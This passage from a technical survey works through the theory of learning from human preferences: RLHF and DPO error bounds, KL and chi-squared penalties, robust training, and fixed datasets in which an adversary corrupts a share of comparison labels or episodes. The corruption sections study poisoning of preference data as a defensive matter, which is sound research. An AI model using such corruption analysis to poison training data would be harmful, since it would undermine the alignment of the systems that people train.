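For example, let d = 100, Λ = 1 and a = 0.05, and suppose the reference policy gives the best response with probability 0.001. The KL divergence is then ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9. If K is zero, the bounds are as follows.

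| Comparisons | Reward learning, β = 0 | DPO, β = √(d/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 1 million | 0.11 | 0.079 |
| 100 million | 0.10 | 0.008 |

Both bounds need qualification. The term 2a is valid only if a bounds the error of the function that the fit approaches, which may not be the function in the class closest to the true reward. For example, suppose four responses W, X, Y and Z have features (0, 0), (0.1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and true rewards of 0, 0.09, 0 and 0.7. Weights of 0.082 and 0.7 put every reward within 0.082 of the truth. But if people compare only W with X and W with Z, the fit approaches weights of 0.9 and 0.7, which match the true reward differences in both pairs exactly. Y then gets a learned reward of 0.9, and a policy that picks it loses 0.7 compared with picking Z, far more than 2 × 0.082.

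For DPO, the assumption that K stays bounded is doubtful. The definition of the penalized objective implies that βK equals the gap in penalized value between the best policy overall and the best policy in the class. Nika and colleagues assume that the class contains the best policy overall, which makes K zero. But that policy's weights grow in proportion to 1/β, and the class limits the length of the weight vector, so their assumption fails when β is small enough.

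Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each half the time, and no policy in the class can give the better one more than 90% of the time. Then βK is 0.068 at β = 0.1 and 0.097 at β = 0.01. As β shrinks further, βK approaches 0.1 instead of zero, because K grows roughly in proportion to 1/β. DPO's advantage therefore requires a policy class that can represent nearly deterministic policies.

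### When each method wins

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of linear rewards and compares the methods by penalized true value. With unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, the result depends on which class is too small.

| Reward class contains r* | Policy class contains the best penalized policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
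| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Reward learning is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

In the second case, reward learning finds r* and then the best available policy. DPO can find a worse policy because it minimizes errors in predicted choices rather than maximizing value. Online DPO, which collects comparisons of new responses during training, may not eliminate this gap. In the last case, reward learning and DPO perform equally well if their classes represent the same set of rewards, and online DPO can then outperform both.

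Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has a harder task than the reward model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To assign the right probability to the next token, it must in effect predict the rewards of all the ways the reference policy might continue, whereas the reward model only has to score the finished response. So the reward class is not necessarily the one that is too small, even when the reward model has far fewer parameters than the policy. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion.

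This difference also affects how many comparisons each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward of the first token depends on only k of d features, but the values that DPO must learn depend on all d. With n comparisons, the squared error of reward learning is of order k ln(d)/n, while that of DPO is at least of order d/n once n exceeds roughly d². If d = 4,096 and k = 10, reward learning needs about 49 times fewer comparisons. But Shi and colleagues cite a measurement that 4.2% to 7.5% of the features were enough for an effective reward model, and at that level reward learning needs only 1.6 to 2.9 times fewer.

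The smaller error also requires an estimator that limits the number of nonzero weights, and that estimator is hard to compute. For the efficient alternative, Shi and colleagues prove only a bound of order √(k ln(d)/n). When n exceeds d², this bound is larger than d/n, so their theorem does not show that the efficient method beats DPO.

Their small-scale experiments support the general pattern. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and weakened either the policy or the reward model by freezing some of its layers. Reward learning did better than DPO when only the policy was weakened, and worse when only the reward model was. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the separate reward model also ranked responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, and the margin was larger with fewer comparisons.

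### Feedback that is biased on some prompts

A large enough reward class doesn't help if the labels themselves favor the wrong response. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies feedback that is biased on a fixed share h of prompts. The proof considers two possible worlds whose true rewards differ only on those prompts, so a learner that cannot tell the worlds apart must do badly in one of them. It gives a gap of at least

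(g/4) × e^(−nhκ),

where g is the loss from following the wrong world's best policy, and κ measures how much one label reveals about which world is the real one.

If h = 5%, each wrong choice on those prompts lowers the reward by 1, and 60% of labels favor one side, then g = 0.05 and κ = 0.081. The lower bound is 0.008 at 100 comparisons and 0.0002 at 1,000. It shrinks quickly because the formula assumes the labels favor the better response, though only weakly.

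Systematically misleading labels are worse, and Gaikwad's description of the two worlds in fact fits this case. In the first world, A is better and 60% of labels favor A. In the second, B is better, but 60% of labels still favor A. Because the labels have the same distribution in both worlds, no algorithm can use them to tell the worlds apart, however many it collects. Any algorithm therefore has a gap of at least g/2 = 0.025 in one of the two.

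Gaikwad proposes an oracle that flags the affected prompts. With weak labels, about 3,900 prompts are then enough for an expected gap of 0.001, and people need to label only the 200 or so that the oracle flags. With misleading labels, a flag is useless unless it also shows the direction of the bias. Determining that direction takes other evidence, such as an expert's check of some answers.

### Training for the worst nearby distribution

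Distributionally robust training is one way to prepare for a shift between the training data and later use. It minimizes the largest average loss over all distributions within a distance ρ of the training distribution, whereas ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training distribution alone. The choice of distance measure determines which shifts it protects against.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses KL divergence and Wasserstein distance; the latter also accounts for how far the probability moves. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*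 (Sahu and Wells, 2026) adds the chi-squared divergence, the average squared relative change in probability.

Suppose one kind of comparison makes up 0.1% of the training data and ρ = 0.1. The table shows how common that kind can become within each set. The same ρ does not mean an equally large shift under different distances.

| Distance | Largest share | Can new kinds of comparison appear? |
|---|---|---|
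| Total variation | 10.1% | Yes |
| KL divergence | 3.7% | No |
| Chi-squared | 1.1% | No |
| Wasserstein | Depends on how similar the other comparisons are | Yes, if similar to existing ones |

In practice, even total variation gives little protection against new kinds of comparison, because Mandal and colleagues' algorithm can only reweight examples that are already in the data. For each small batch, it finds the example weights within distance ρ of equal weights that make the loss largest, then updates the model using those weights.

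Mandal and colleagues prove separate bounds for the reward model and the policy. For linear rewards, bringing the reward model's robust loss within a tolerance t of its minimum takes on the order of 1/t² updates with 1/t² examples each, or 1/t⁴ examples in total. The policy theorem bounds the policy's penalized value under the worst nearby distribution, but it uses the learned reward instead of the true one. Neither theorem bounds the gap in value caused by error in the learned reward.

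Xu and colleagues proved that the error in the weights of robust DPO shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. At the slower rate, halving the error would take 16 times as many comparisons, rather than four times as many. Sahu and Wells later showed that the slower rate came from the proof. They bounded the squared error by order d/n for their own method and for both of Xu and colleagues' methods, which restores the n^(−1/2) rate.

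The theorem of Xu and colleagues also assumes that every distribution in the set covers all feature directions, which is a much stronger condition than coverage by the training data. If only 0.2% of comparisons involve some feature, a distribution that omits them all has a KL divergence of just 0.002 from the training data. If ρ is larger than that, the set includes this distribution and the assumption fails. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases with the rare responses that cause an error-regret mismatch.

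Moderate robustness helped somewhat in experiments. Mandal and colleagues trained reward models from a 2-billion-parameter model on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a set of ranking tasks. Average accuracy was 72.3% with ordinary training, 72.9% with robust training at ρ = 0.2, and 46.4% at ρ = 1. The 0.6-point gain at ρ = 0.2 is about the size of the standard errors. At that setting, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning tasks but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat comparisons.

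Xu and colleagues trained small models on preferences that mostly rewarded one emotion, then tested them as the weight shifted toward another. Models trained with ordinary DPO got worse, while those trained with the robust versions remained stable. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a robust version scored up to 24% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 3% for ordinary DPO. But ordinary DPO scored 7% to 8% with a model an eighth of the size, so it had probably damaged the larger model. Part of the robust version's gain may therefore come from avoiding that damage.

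These methods are designed for changes in the prompts or in people's preferences, but policy training itself causes a much larger shift. In the chatbot example, the policy that always gives the harmful answer is at a total variation distance of 0.999 from the data. ρ would have to be almost 1 to include that policy, and at values that high the reward models in Mandal and colleagues' experiment did little better than guessing on most tasks.

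Robust training can also make wrong labels more harmful, because it gives extra weight to the examples with the highest loss. If the learned reward difference is 3, a label that agrees with it has a loss of 0.049 and a reversed label has a loss of 3.05. In a batch of 64 examples with ρ = 0.2, the total variation method raises the weight of the highest-loss example from 1.6% to 21.6%, and that example may well be mislabelled.

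## Staying close to a reference policy

The usual penalty for departing from the reference policy turns the true value of a policy π into a penalized value,

J_β(π) = (average true reward of π) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy and KL(π, π_ref) is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the responses that π gives. If the reference policy gives a response 1% of the time and π always gives it, the KL divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6. With β = 0.1, the penalty is then 0.46.

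The policy with the highest penalized value has a formula,

π_β(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(r*(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, point out that computing Z for a language model means summing over all possible token sequences, so developers can only approximate π_β. Most of the theorems below assume that one can sample from the formula exactly, with the learned reward in place of r*.

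Since 2024, several papers have proved that getting close to π_β takes far fewer comparisons than getting close to the policy with the highest true reward. Most of this saving disappears when the policy is judged by its true reward instead of its penalized value.

### Why small reward errors cost so little

Solving the formula for the reward gives r* = β ln(π_β/π_ref) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the penalized value of any policy π leaves

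J_β(π_β) − J_β(π) = β × KL(π, π_β).

The left side is the penalized gap. It is zero when π equals π_β, and near π_β it grows with the square of the distance.

Suppose two responses have equal true rewards, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 0.1. If the first response's learned reward is 0.02 higher, the trained policy gives that response 55% of the time, and the penalized gap is 0.0005. In general, an error of e produces a gap of about e²/(8β), so halving the error cuts the gap to a quarter. Without the penalty, the policy always picks the response with the higher learned reward, so an error of 0.02 can lower the true reward by almost 0.02.

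Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. The penalized gap is at most the squared reward error divided by β, with the error averaged over the responses of some policy between π_β and the trained one. The squared error of a fitted reward falls in proportion to 1/n, so the penalized gap does too, and the n needed for a gap of ε grows as 1/(βε). Earlier proofs for the penalized objective split the gap into three brackets, as in the first section. They do not use the curvature, so they give 1/ε².

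### The bounds for comparisons

The same paper proves a lower bound for preference feedback. If β is below 0.25 and ε is below 1/256, then for every algorithm there is a problem on which it needs at least on the order of

min( ln N/(βε), ln N/ε² )

comparisons to reach a penalized gap of ε. Here N is the covering number of the reward class, the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within a small distance of one of them.

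With β = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and ln N = 100, the first term is 1 million and the second is 100 million, up to constants. The bound is therefore 1 million.

The construction behind the bound explains both terms. It has about ln N prompts, each with two responses, one better than the other by a small amount c. Identifying the better response takes on the order of 1/c² labels per prompt. Under a strong penalty, a wrong guess creates a penalized gap of about c²/β, so a gap of 0.001 corresponds to c = 0.01, or 10,000 labels for each of 100 prompts. Under a very weak penalty, the gap is about c, so c = 0.001 and each prompt takes a million labels. The two terms are equal when ε = β.

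To match the first term, the paper uses a method that collects comparisons twice:

1. Draw m pairs of responses from the reference policy, have people compare them, and fit a reward.
2. Compute the best penalized policy for this reward.
3. Draw n new pairs from that policy, and have people compare them.
4. Fit the reward again to all the comparisons, and return the best penalized policy for it.

The first stage only has to bring the reward error below about β for every response. Changing the reward by β changes a response's probability by at most a constant factor, so the intermediate policy already covers everything that the final policy might do. With probability at least 1 − 6δ, the final penalized gap is of order ε if

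- m is of order Λ²_max × exp(B) × ln(N/δ)/β², and
- n is of order exp(B) × ln(N/δ)/(βε).

B is the range of the rewards, and exp(B) accounts for the slope of the logistic function. Λ²_max is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the squared reward error on a response to the average squared error on the reference policy's responses. For linear rewards, it is the square of the largest coverage factor of any single response, up to a constant.

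Coverage affects only the first stage, where the number of comparisons does not depend on ε. For β = 0.1, ε = 0.001, B = 1, ln N = 100, δ = 0.01 and Λ²_max = 1,000, the first stage takes about 28 million comparisons and the second 2.8 million, ignoring constant factors. If coverage multiplied the second number instead, the total would be 2.8 billion. The paper describes the sample complexity as 1/ε for small ε, but in this example the first stage needs more comparisons than the second until ε falls below 0.0001.

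### Covering one policy instead of all

The two-stage method needs new labels during training, and its first stage needs coverage of every response. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements by combining the penalty with pessimism. Its algorithm fits a reward to a fixed dataset, subtracts an uncertainty term from each response's reward, and returns the policy that maximizes this lowered reward minus the penalty.

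Pessimism helps here for a different reason than in the unpenalized case. The bound averages the squared error over an unknown policy between π_β and the trained one, so earlier proofs needed coverage of every policy. If the learned reward never exceeds the true reward, moving from π_β toward the trained policy shifts probability away from the responses whose rewards are most underestimated. Those responses have the largest squared errors, so the average is highest at π_β, and covering π_β is enough.

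The number of comparisons is then of order Λ²_β × ln N/(βε), where Λ²_β is the coverage ratio averaged over the responses of π_β. Suppose a prompt has eleven responses, one with reference probability 0.001 and the others with about 0.1 each. Λ²_max is about 1,000, but if π_β is close to the reference policy, Λ²_β is only about 11. The paper's main theorems use observed numerical rewards, and an appendix extends them to comparisons.

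For observed rewards and finite lists of prompts and responses, the number of samples needed is now known up to logarithmic factors for every penalty weight β. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds of order SAC*/(ε × max(ε, β)), where S is the number of prompts, A is the number of responses, and C* is the largest ratio between a response's probability under π_β and under the reference policy. With S = 100, A = 10, C* = 5 and ε = 0.01, the bound gives about 5 million observed rewards at β = 0.1 and 50 million when β is 0.01 or less.

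Online learning has a similar threshold. For K responses with numerical rewards, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that the total penalized loss over T rounds must grow as √(KT) when β is below about √(K/T). For larger β, the loss grows only logarithmically with T.

### Greedy sampling and small penalty weights

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* fits the reward to comparisons by maximum likelihood and returns the best penalized policy for the fitted reward, without the uncertainty terms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate for π_β gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of its probability under the reference policy. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every candidate to some extent.

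When the comparisons come from the reference policy, the theorem requires

n ≥ 6 × exp(2/β + 1) × ln(N/δ)/(βε).

For β = 1, ε = 0.001, ln N = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is about 12 million comparisons, and lowering β to 0.1 raises it to 8 quadrillion. In the paper's simulations, greedy sampling did almost as well as methods that favor uncertain responses, but every simulation used β = 1, where the exponential factor is small.

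Some exponential growth is unavoidable for a greedy policy. Suppose every response has a true reward of 0 and one has a reference probability of 1 in 22,026, which is exp(−10). This response has a 64% chance of never appearing in 5,000 comparisons of pairs from the reference policy. If it never appears, the fit may assign it a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the trained policy then produces this response half the time, and the penalized gap is 0.43. A pessimistic algorithm would assign a low reward to an uncompared response.

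### Many steps

For tasks with many steps, Andrew Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, found the best possible rate, but for a different kind of data. The rewards are known, there are no comparisons, and the learner uses a simulator to sample what happens after each action. With K state-action pairs and an effective horizon of H steps, it needs on the order of

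KH³/(ε × max(ε, β))

sampled transitions for small ε, up to logarithms. With 50 pairs, H = 5, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 6 million, compared with 62 million without a penalty. The best earlier guarantee that used the penalty grew as H⁵/(βε), which in this example is worse than ignoring the penalty altogether.

The proof's advantage comes from tracking how errors at successive steps are related, instead of adding up the worst case at each step. The factor H³ comes from episodes that revisit states, because the same estimation error then counts at each visit. In simulations of one small problem, the leading constant grew as H^3.07 with repeated visits and as H^2.06 when each state could occur only once.

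This theorem concerns learning an environment. A language model writing a response has no environment to learn, because the next state is always the text so far plus one token. The theorem does not cover the additional comparisons needed to learn a reward.

| Result | Data | Samples for a penalized gap of ε | What the data must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage sampling (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) | Comparisons | exp(B) ln N × (Λ²_max/β² + 1/(βε)) | Every response |
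| Pessimism with a penalty (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) | Observed rewards or comparisons | Λ²_β ln N/(βε) | π_β |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | Comparisons | exp(2/β) ln N/(βε) | The reference policy |
| Finite lists (Ji and colleagues) | Observed rewards | SAC*/(ε max(ε, β)) | π_β |
| Many steps (Andrew Liu) | Known rewards, sampled transitions | KH³/(ε max(ε, β)) | Every state-action pair |

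The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors other than ln N.

### Translating back to the true reward

Let p be the policy with the highest true reward and q the trained policy. A policy's true value is its penalized value plus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy, so

true gap = J_β(p) − J_β(q) + β KL(p, π_ref) − β KL(q, π_ref).

The first difference is at most the penalized gap of q, because no policy has a higher penalized value than π_β. The last term is never positive. Therefore

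true gap ≤ penalized gap + β × KL(p, π_ref).

If the reference policy gives the best response with probability 1 in 10,000, a policy that always gives that response has a KL divergence of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21 from the reference. At β = 0.1, this adds 0.92 to the bound on the gap in true reward. Because rewards run from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.001 in the penalized objective then guarantees almost nothing about the true reward.

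The actual loss can be smaller, since the inequality drops a term. Suppose the best response has a reward 0.74 higher than the others, which all have the same reward. Even if the rewards are known exactly, π_β gives the best response only 14% of the time, and its loss is 0.64. This is close to the largest loss possible with two reward levels, and more comparisons cannot reduce it.

Reducing β does. To guarantee a true gap of ε, one can allow ε/2 for the penalized gap and ε/2 for the extra term, which requires β = ε/(2 KL(p, π_ref)). Substituting both into the fast rate ln N/(βε) gives

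n = 4 × KL(p, π_ref) × ln N/ε².

The rate is again 1/ε². For ε = 0.1 and ln N = 100, β must be about 0.0054 and n is about 370,000, ignoring constants. The other bounds also get worse, as the first stage of the two-stage method grows with 1/β² and the exponential factor for greedy sampling becomes 10^160. Andrew Liu reaches the same conclusion for episodes with many steps, where β must be even smaller because the penalty adds up over the episode.

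No proof can establish the 1/ε rate for the true reward in general, because the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues for fixed datasets rules it out. The fast rates are useful to developers who want the policy to stay near the reference model, for example to preserve fluency, and who would choose the same β even if they knew r* exactly.

### Why a KL penalty is not full pessimism

A penalty also acts as pessimism if it is at least as large as the possible overestimate of a policy's reward. The confidence sets in the section on fixed datasets guarantee this directly, but a KL penalty does not because it grows too slowly for rare responses.

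Suppose the comparisons come from the reference policy, and the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of ρ on that policy's responses, ignoring any constant shift for each prompt. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the learned reward can overestimate the average reward of a policy π by at most ρ√C(π), where C(π) is the average of π/π_ref over the responses of π. If a policy always gives the same response, and the reference policy gives that response with probability p, then C is 1/p and the KL divergence is ln(1/p). If p falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, the KL penalty doubles, but the possible overestimate grows a hundredfold unless the reward class limits it.

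C(π) is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, so a chi-squared penalty does keep up. If the penalty is βC(π), it exceeds the possible overestimate except for a remainder of at most ρ²/(4β), whichever policy training selects. Comparing the trained policy with any target policy p then gives

true gap ≤ ρ√C(p) + βC(p) + ρ²/(4β).

Setting β = ρ/(2√C(p)) makes this 2ρ√C(p). The guarantee applies to the true reward, without a penalty, and depends only on how well the data cover the target policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves a bound of this form with β in the same proportion to the reward error. A developer does not know C(p) for the best policy, but setting β = ρ still gives a gap that shrinks in proportion to ρ.

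For example, suppose a common response has a true reward of 0.5. A bad response with reference probability 1 in 10,000 has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1. All other responses are rare enough to ignore. The root-mean-square error ρ is only 0.01, so the rule sets β to 0.005. With the chi-squared penalty, the policy gives the bad response 0.5% of the time. With a KL penalty of the same weight, it gives the bad response almost always and loses 0.5 in true reward.

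In this example, the two responses are equally likely when β is about 0.054, and a β above that threshold would make the KL penalty safe. But if more data reduce ρ to 0.0001, the same mistake is still possible for a response with a probability of 1 in 100 million, and the threshold falls only to 0.027. The KL penalty weight can therefore shrink only logarithmically with the reward error, and so can the loss that the penalty causes.

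The two penalties differ so much because the ratio of a response's probability to its probability under the reference policy grows exponentially with the reward under the KL penalty, but only linearly under the chi-squared penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL penalty lets a response become up to 22,026 times as likely as under the reference policy, while the chi-squared penalty allows at most a factor of 6.

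Chi-squared preference optimization, proposed in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, applies this idea to DPO with one small change. It replaces DPO's reward for a response, β ln(π/π_ref), with β(π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref)), which corresponds to a mixture of the KL and chi-squared penalties.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove that with a chi-squared penalty, reaching a penalized gap of ε takes on the order of ln N/(βε) comparisons, regardless of coverage. Converting this bound to the true reward brings back a dependence on coverage, because it adds β times the chi-squared divergence, halved in their convention. This extra term is about 500 for a best response with reference probability 1 in 10,000 and β = 0.1. Reducing it to order ε requires a β of order ε/C(p), and n is then of order C(p) ln N/ε².

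### The supervised loss as a regularizer

Another remedy keeps the KL penalty and adds a term that many developers already use. A 2024 paper by Zhihan Liu and colleagues starts from a game between a policy and an adversary who chooses the reward function. The adversary tries to make the policy look worse than a baseline policy, but is penalized for choosing a reward function that fits the comparisons poorly. This is a softer version of using the worst reward function in a confidence set.

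Solving such a game directly would be hard. Under suitable conditions, such as a convex reward class, one can exchange the order of the two choices, so that the policy responds to a known reward r. Its best response is the penalized optimum for r, with a penalized value of β ln Z. The adversary therefore minimizes β ln Z minus the baseline's average reward, plus the cost of a poor fit. By the formula for the reward, β ln Z − r(a) equals −β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)). The game reduces to minimizing

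DPO loss − (a constant) × β × (average of ln π over the baseline's responses).

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss, which trains a model to imitate given responses. If the baseline consists of the preferred responses in the dataset, the method is DPO plus imitation of those responses.

The extra supervised term can separate policies that have the same DPO loss. Suppose three responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and people have compared only A and B. With β = 0.1 and a fitted reward difference of 0.1, DPO requires A to be 2.7 times as likely as B but does not constrain C's probability. A policy with probabilities of 73%, 27% and nearly 0% therefore has the same DPO loss as one with 0.73%, 0.27% and 99%. The second policy corresponds to a learned reward for C that is 0.88 above that of A, although the data contain no evidence about C. The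 supervised loss on A is 0.31 for the first policy and 4.9 for the second, so adding this loss favours the first.

*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) restates the resulting guarantee. For any target policy p in the class, the trained policy's penalized value falls short of p's by at most order exp(2R) × C(p)/√n, up to logarithms. R is the range of the rewards, and C(p) now measures how well the policy that generated the data covers p. The bound shrinks at the slower rate of 1/√n, and doubling C(p) quadruples the required n, whereas it only doubles n under the chi-squared bound. Because the guarantee is for the penalized value, bounding the shortfall in true reward requires adding β × KL(p, π_ref).

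With a penalty, a nearly optimal policy produces data that cover π_β well. Huang and colleagues prove that the policy's coverage factor is at most 1 plus a constant times its penalized gap divided by β. For β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy with a penalized gap of 0.1 has a factor of at most 1.93. But the constant grows roughly as exp(2/β), so at β = 0.1, guaranteeing a factor of 2 would require a penalized gap of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

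## A fixed dataset in which some comparisons are corrupted

The earlier bounds for fixed datasets assume that every label is an honest choice. If an adversary has altered a share ζ of the records, the bound on the gap gains a term that depends on ζ and doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The size of this term also depends on what the adversary can alter and how well the data cover the target policy.

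Mandal and colleagues published the first guarantees for this problem in 2024 and revised them in July 2026. Their adversary can rewrite episodes as well as labels. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features of the state and action, with separate weights for each of the H steps. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit the reward weights by trimmed likelihood, which ignores the share ζ of records that fit worst.
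2. Form a confidence set of all weights that explain the data nearly as well as the fit does, with a margin that allows for the corrupted records.
3. Find a pessimistic policy for this set, using an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm that itself tolerates corrupted records.

They use a random half of the records for the reward and the other half for the policy.

The margin in the second step can be wide. The part that allows for corruption is 6ζH√d in average log-likelihood per record, which is 0.6 for ζ = 1%, H = 1 and d = 100. With true rewards between 0 and 1, uncorrupted labels have an average log loss of at least 0.58 under the true reward, compared with 0.69 under a reward function that is zero everywhere. The confidence set would therefore normally include the zero function, however many comparisons there are.

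### Trimmed likelihood

Trimmed likelihood estimation chooses the weights and the subset of (1 − ζ)n records that together have the highest likelihood. An exact search is intractable in general, so the algorithm alternates between discarding the ζn records that are least probable under the current weights and refitting the weights to the rest. It stops when the likelihood barely improves.

In the first section's example, A won 73 of 100 comparisons, and the fitted reward difference was 0.99. Trimming with ζ = 0.1 discards ten votes for B in each case below.

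| What the adversary does | Votes for A and B | Ordinary fit | Trimmed fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73 and 27 | 0.99 | 1.46 |
| Reverses ten votes for A | 63 and 37 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Reverses ten votes for B | 83 and 17 | 1.59 | 2.47 |

Trimming helps only when the adversary alters episodes, because it can't distinguish a false label from an honest vote for the worse option. Zhou and colleagues later proved that ordinary maximum likelihood is enough when the adversary changes only labels. Altered episodes can do more damage, since one record with extreme features can shift the fit a long way. The revised proof by Mandal and colleagues therefore also relies on a filter that removes records with atypical features.

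### Three coverage assumptions

Uniform coverage means that the compared episodes differ in every direction of feature space. Let ξ be the smallest mean squared difference in any direction, divided by √H. The trimmed fit is then close to the true weights, so one run of the robust learner is enough, without a confidence set. Ignoring the slope constant for now, the gap is at most of order

((H³ + √(Hd))/ξ) × ζ × e^√ln(1/(2δζ)).

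The last factor grows more slowly than any power of 1/ζ, so Mandal and colleagues describe the bound as nearly proportional to ζ. With δ = 0.05, the factor is still 14 at ζ = 1% and 30 at ζ = 0.01%.

A weaker assumption is that the relative condition number R is finite, which requires the data to cover only the directions in which the target policy differs from a reference. The gap then grows as ζ^(1/4). The robust learner returns a policy and an estimate of its value, and this estimate is off by order √ζ. To find the pessimistic reward, the method needs the slope of the best achievable value with respect to the reward weights, which it estimates from the values at nearby weights. If the values are off by 0.01 and the weights are 0.1 apart, the estimated slope is off by about 0.1. Moving the weights further apart reduces this error but makes the estimate less local. At the best spacing, the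 error in the slope is about the square root of the error in the values, so it is of order ζ^(1/4).

To avoid this loss, Mandal and colleagues built a learner that also returns the average features of its policy. The policy's value is the product of these features and the reward weights, so the features are the slope. The gap then grows only as √ζ. However, this learner also needs a small generalized coverage ratio, ν, which rises steeply when the data cover some direction poorly. If the typical squared difference in a direction is 0.01 instead of 1, the squared coverage factor Λ² gives that direction 100 times as much weight, and ν gives it 10,000 times as much.

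| Coverage assumption | Main dependence on ζ | Reduction in the bound if ζ falls from 1% to 0.01% | Runs of the robust learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nearly ζ | 46-fold | 1 |
| Finite R | ζ^(1/4) | 3.2-fold | H^1.5 d⁵/ζ³ |
| Finite R and ν | √ζ | 10-fold | 1/(ζν) |

With d = 100, H = 1 and ζ = 1%, the middle row requires about 10 quadrillion runs. The theorem requires the same number of comparisons, but that number comes from counting runs in the proof. Because every run reuses the same records, far fewer comparisons may be enough.

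None of the three results is informative at these values. The theorem for uniform coverage requires ξ to be at least 5ζ, but the limit on feature length keeps ξ at or below 4/d, or 0.04, so the theorem allows at most 0.8% corruption. The other two bounds exceed the largest possible gap if R, ν and all constants are 1.

### The missing slope factor

In 2025, Zhou and colleagues pointed out an error in Mandal and colleagues' proof for uniform coverage. Like the clean-data proof, it needs a lower limit on the slope of the logistic function. The correct limit is s, but Mandal and colleagues used 1/4, which is the largest possible slope. Their bound on the gap was therefore missing a factor of 1/s.

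The 2026 revision only partly addresses this criticism and does not cite Zhou and colleagues. The theorem for uniform coverage now contains the factor e^(2√H), but the summary table still omits it. For H = 1 the factor is 7.4, which is more than the 1/s of 5.1 for rewards between 0 and 1. For H = 10 the factor is about 560, but total rewards can differ by 10, which makes 1/s about 22,000. The values differ because the new proof limits the reward difference between two episodes to √H, while the paper allows weight vectors of length up to √(Hd), which permit much larger differences.

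Correcting the factor again would not change the power of ζ. The criticism also does not affect the other two theorems, because their general forms already include 1/s.

### Corrupted labels as logistic regression

Zhou and colleagues consider a simpler, single-step problem in which the adversary alters labels but not responses. They analyze reward learning and DPO together. As the first section explained, fitting a linear reward is a logistic regression. DPO with log-linear policies is also a logistic regression, but it estimates β times the difference between the weights of the best penalized policy and those of the reference policy. In both cases, bounding the error in the estimated weights also bounds the policy's gap.

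They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the maximum-likelihood fit is at most a constant times

√ζ/s + √((d + ln(1/δ))/n)/s,

plus a regularization term that shrinks at nearly the same rate as the sampling term. As in the clean case, this is the root-mean-square error over the compared pairs. The second term is the clean-data bound, and the first is the cost of corruption.

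The square root appears because the adversary can concentrate the false labels where data are scarce. Suppose an adversary corrupts ζ = 1% of the comparisons, all of them involving response C from the first section, and shifts C's learned reward by 1. The squared error averaged over the whole dataset is then 0.01, so the root-mean-square error is 0.1, which is √ζ.

Uniform coverage limits this strategy. With ξ now the smallest mean squared difference in any direction, the error in the weights is at most of order

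ζ/(sξ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)/(sξ).

The first term is proportional to ζ, but 1/ξ is at least d when the feature differences have length at most 1. With d = 100 and ζ = 1%, ζ/ξ is at least 1, so this bound is also uninformative.

The √ζ rate improves on the ζ^(1/4) rate that Mandal and colleagues obtained under a similar coverage condition, and the algorithm is much simpler. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their problem is easier because their adversary can't alter the responses.

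### The corruption floor

Collecting more comparisons reduces only the sampling term. The two terms are equal when

n = (d + ln(1/δ))/ζ.

For d = 100, δ = 0.05 and ζ = 1%, this is 103/0.01, or about 10,300 comparisons. The slope constant doesn't affect the result because it divides both terms. The table leaves out 1/s and the unspecified constants.

| Comparisons | Altered labels | Corruption term | Sampling term |
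|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10,300 | 103 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
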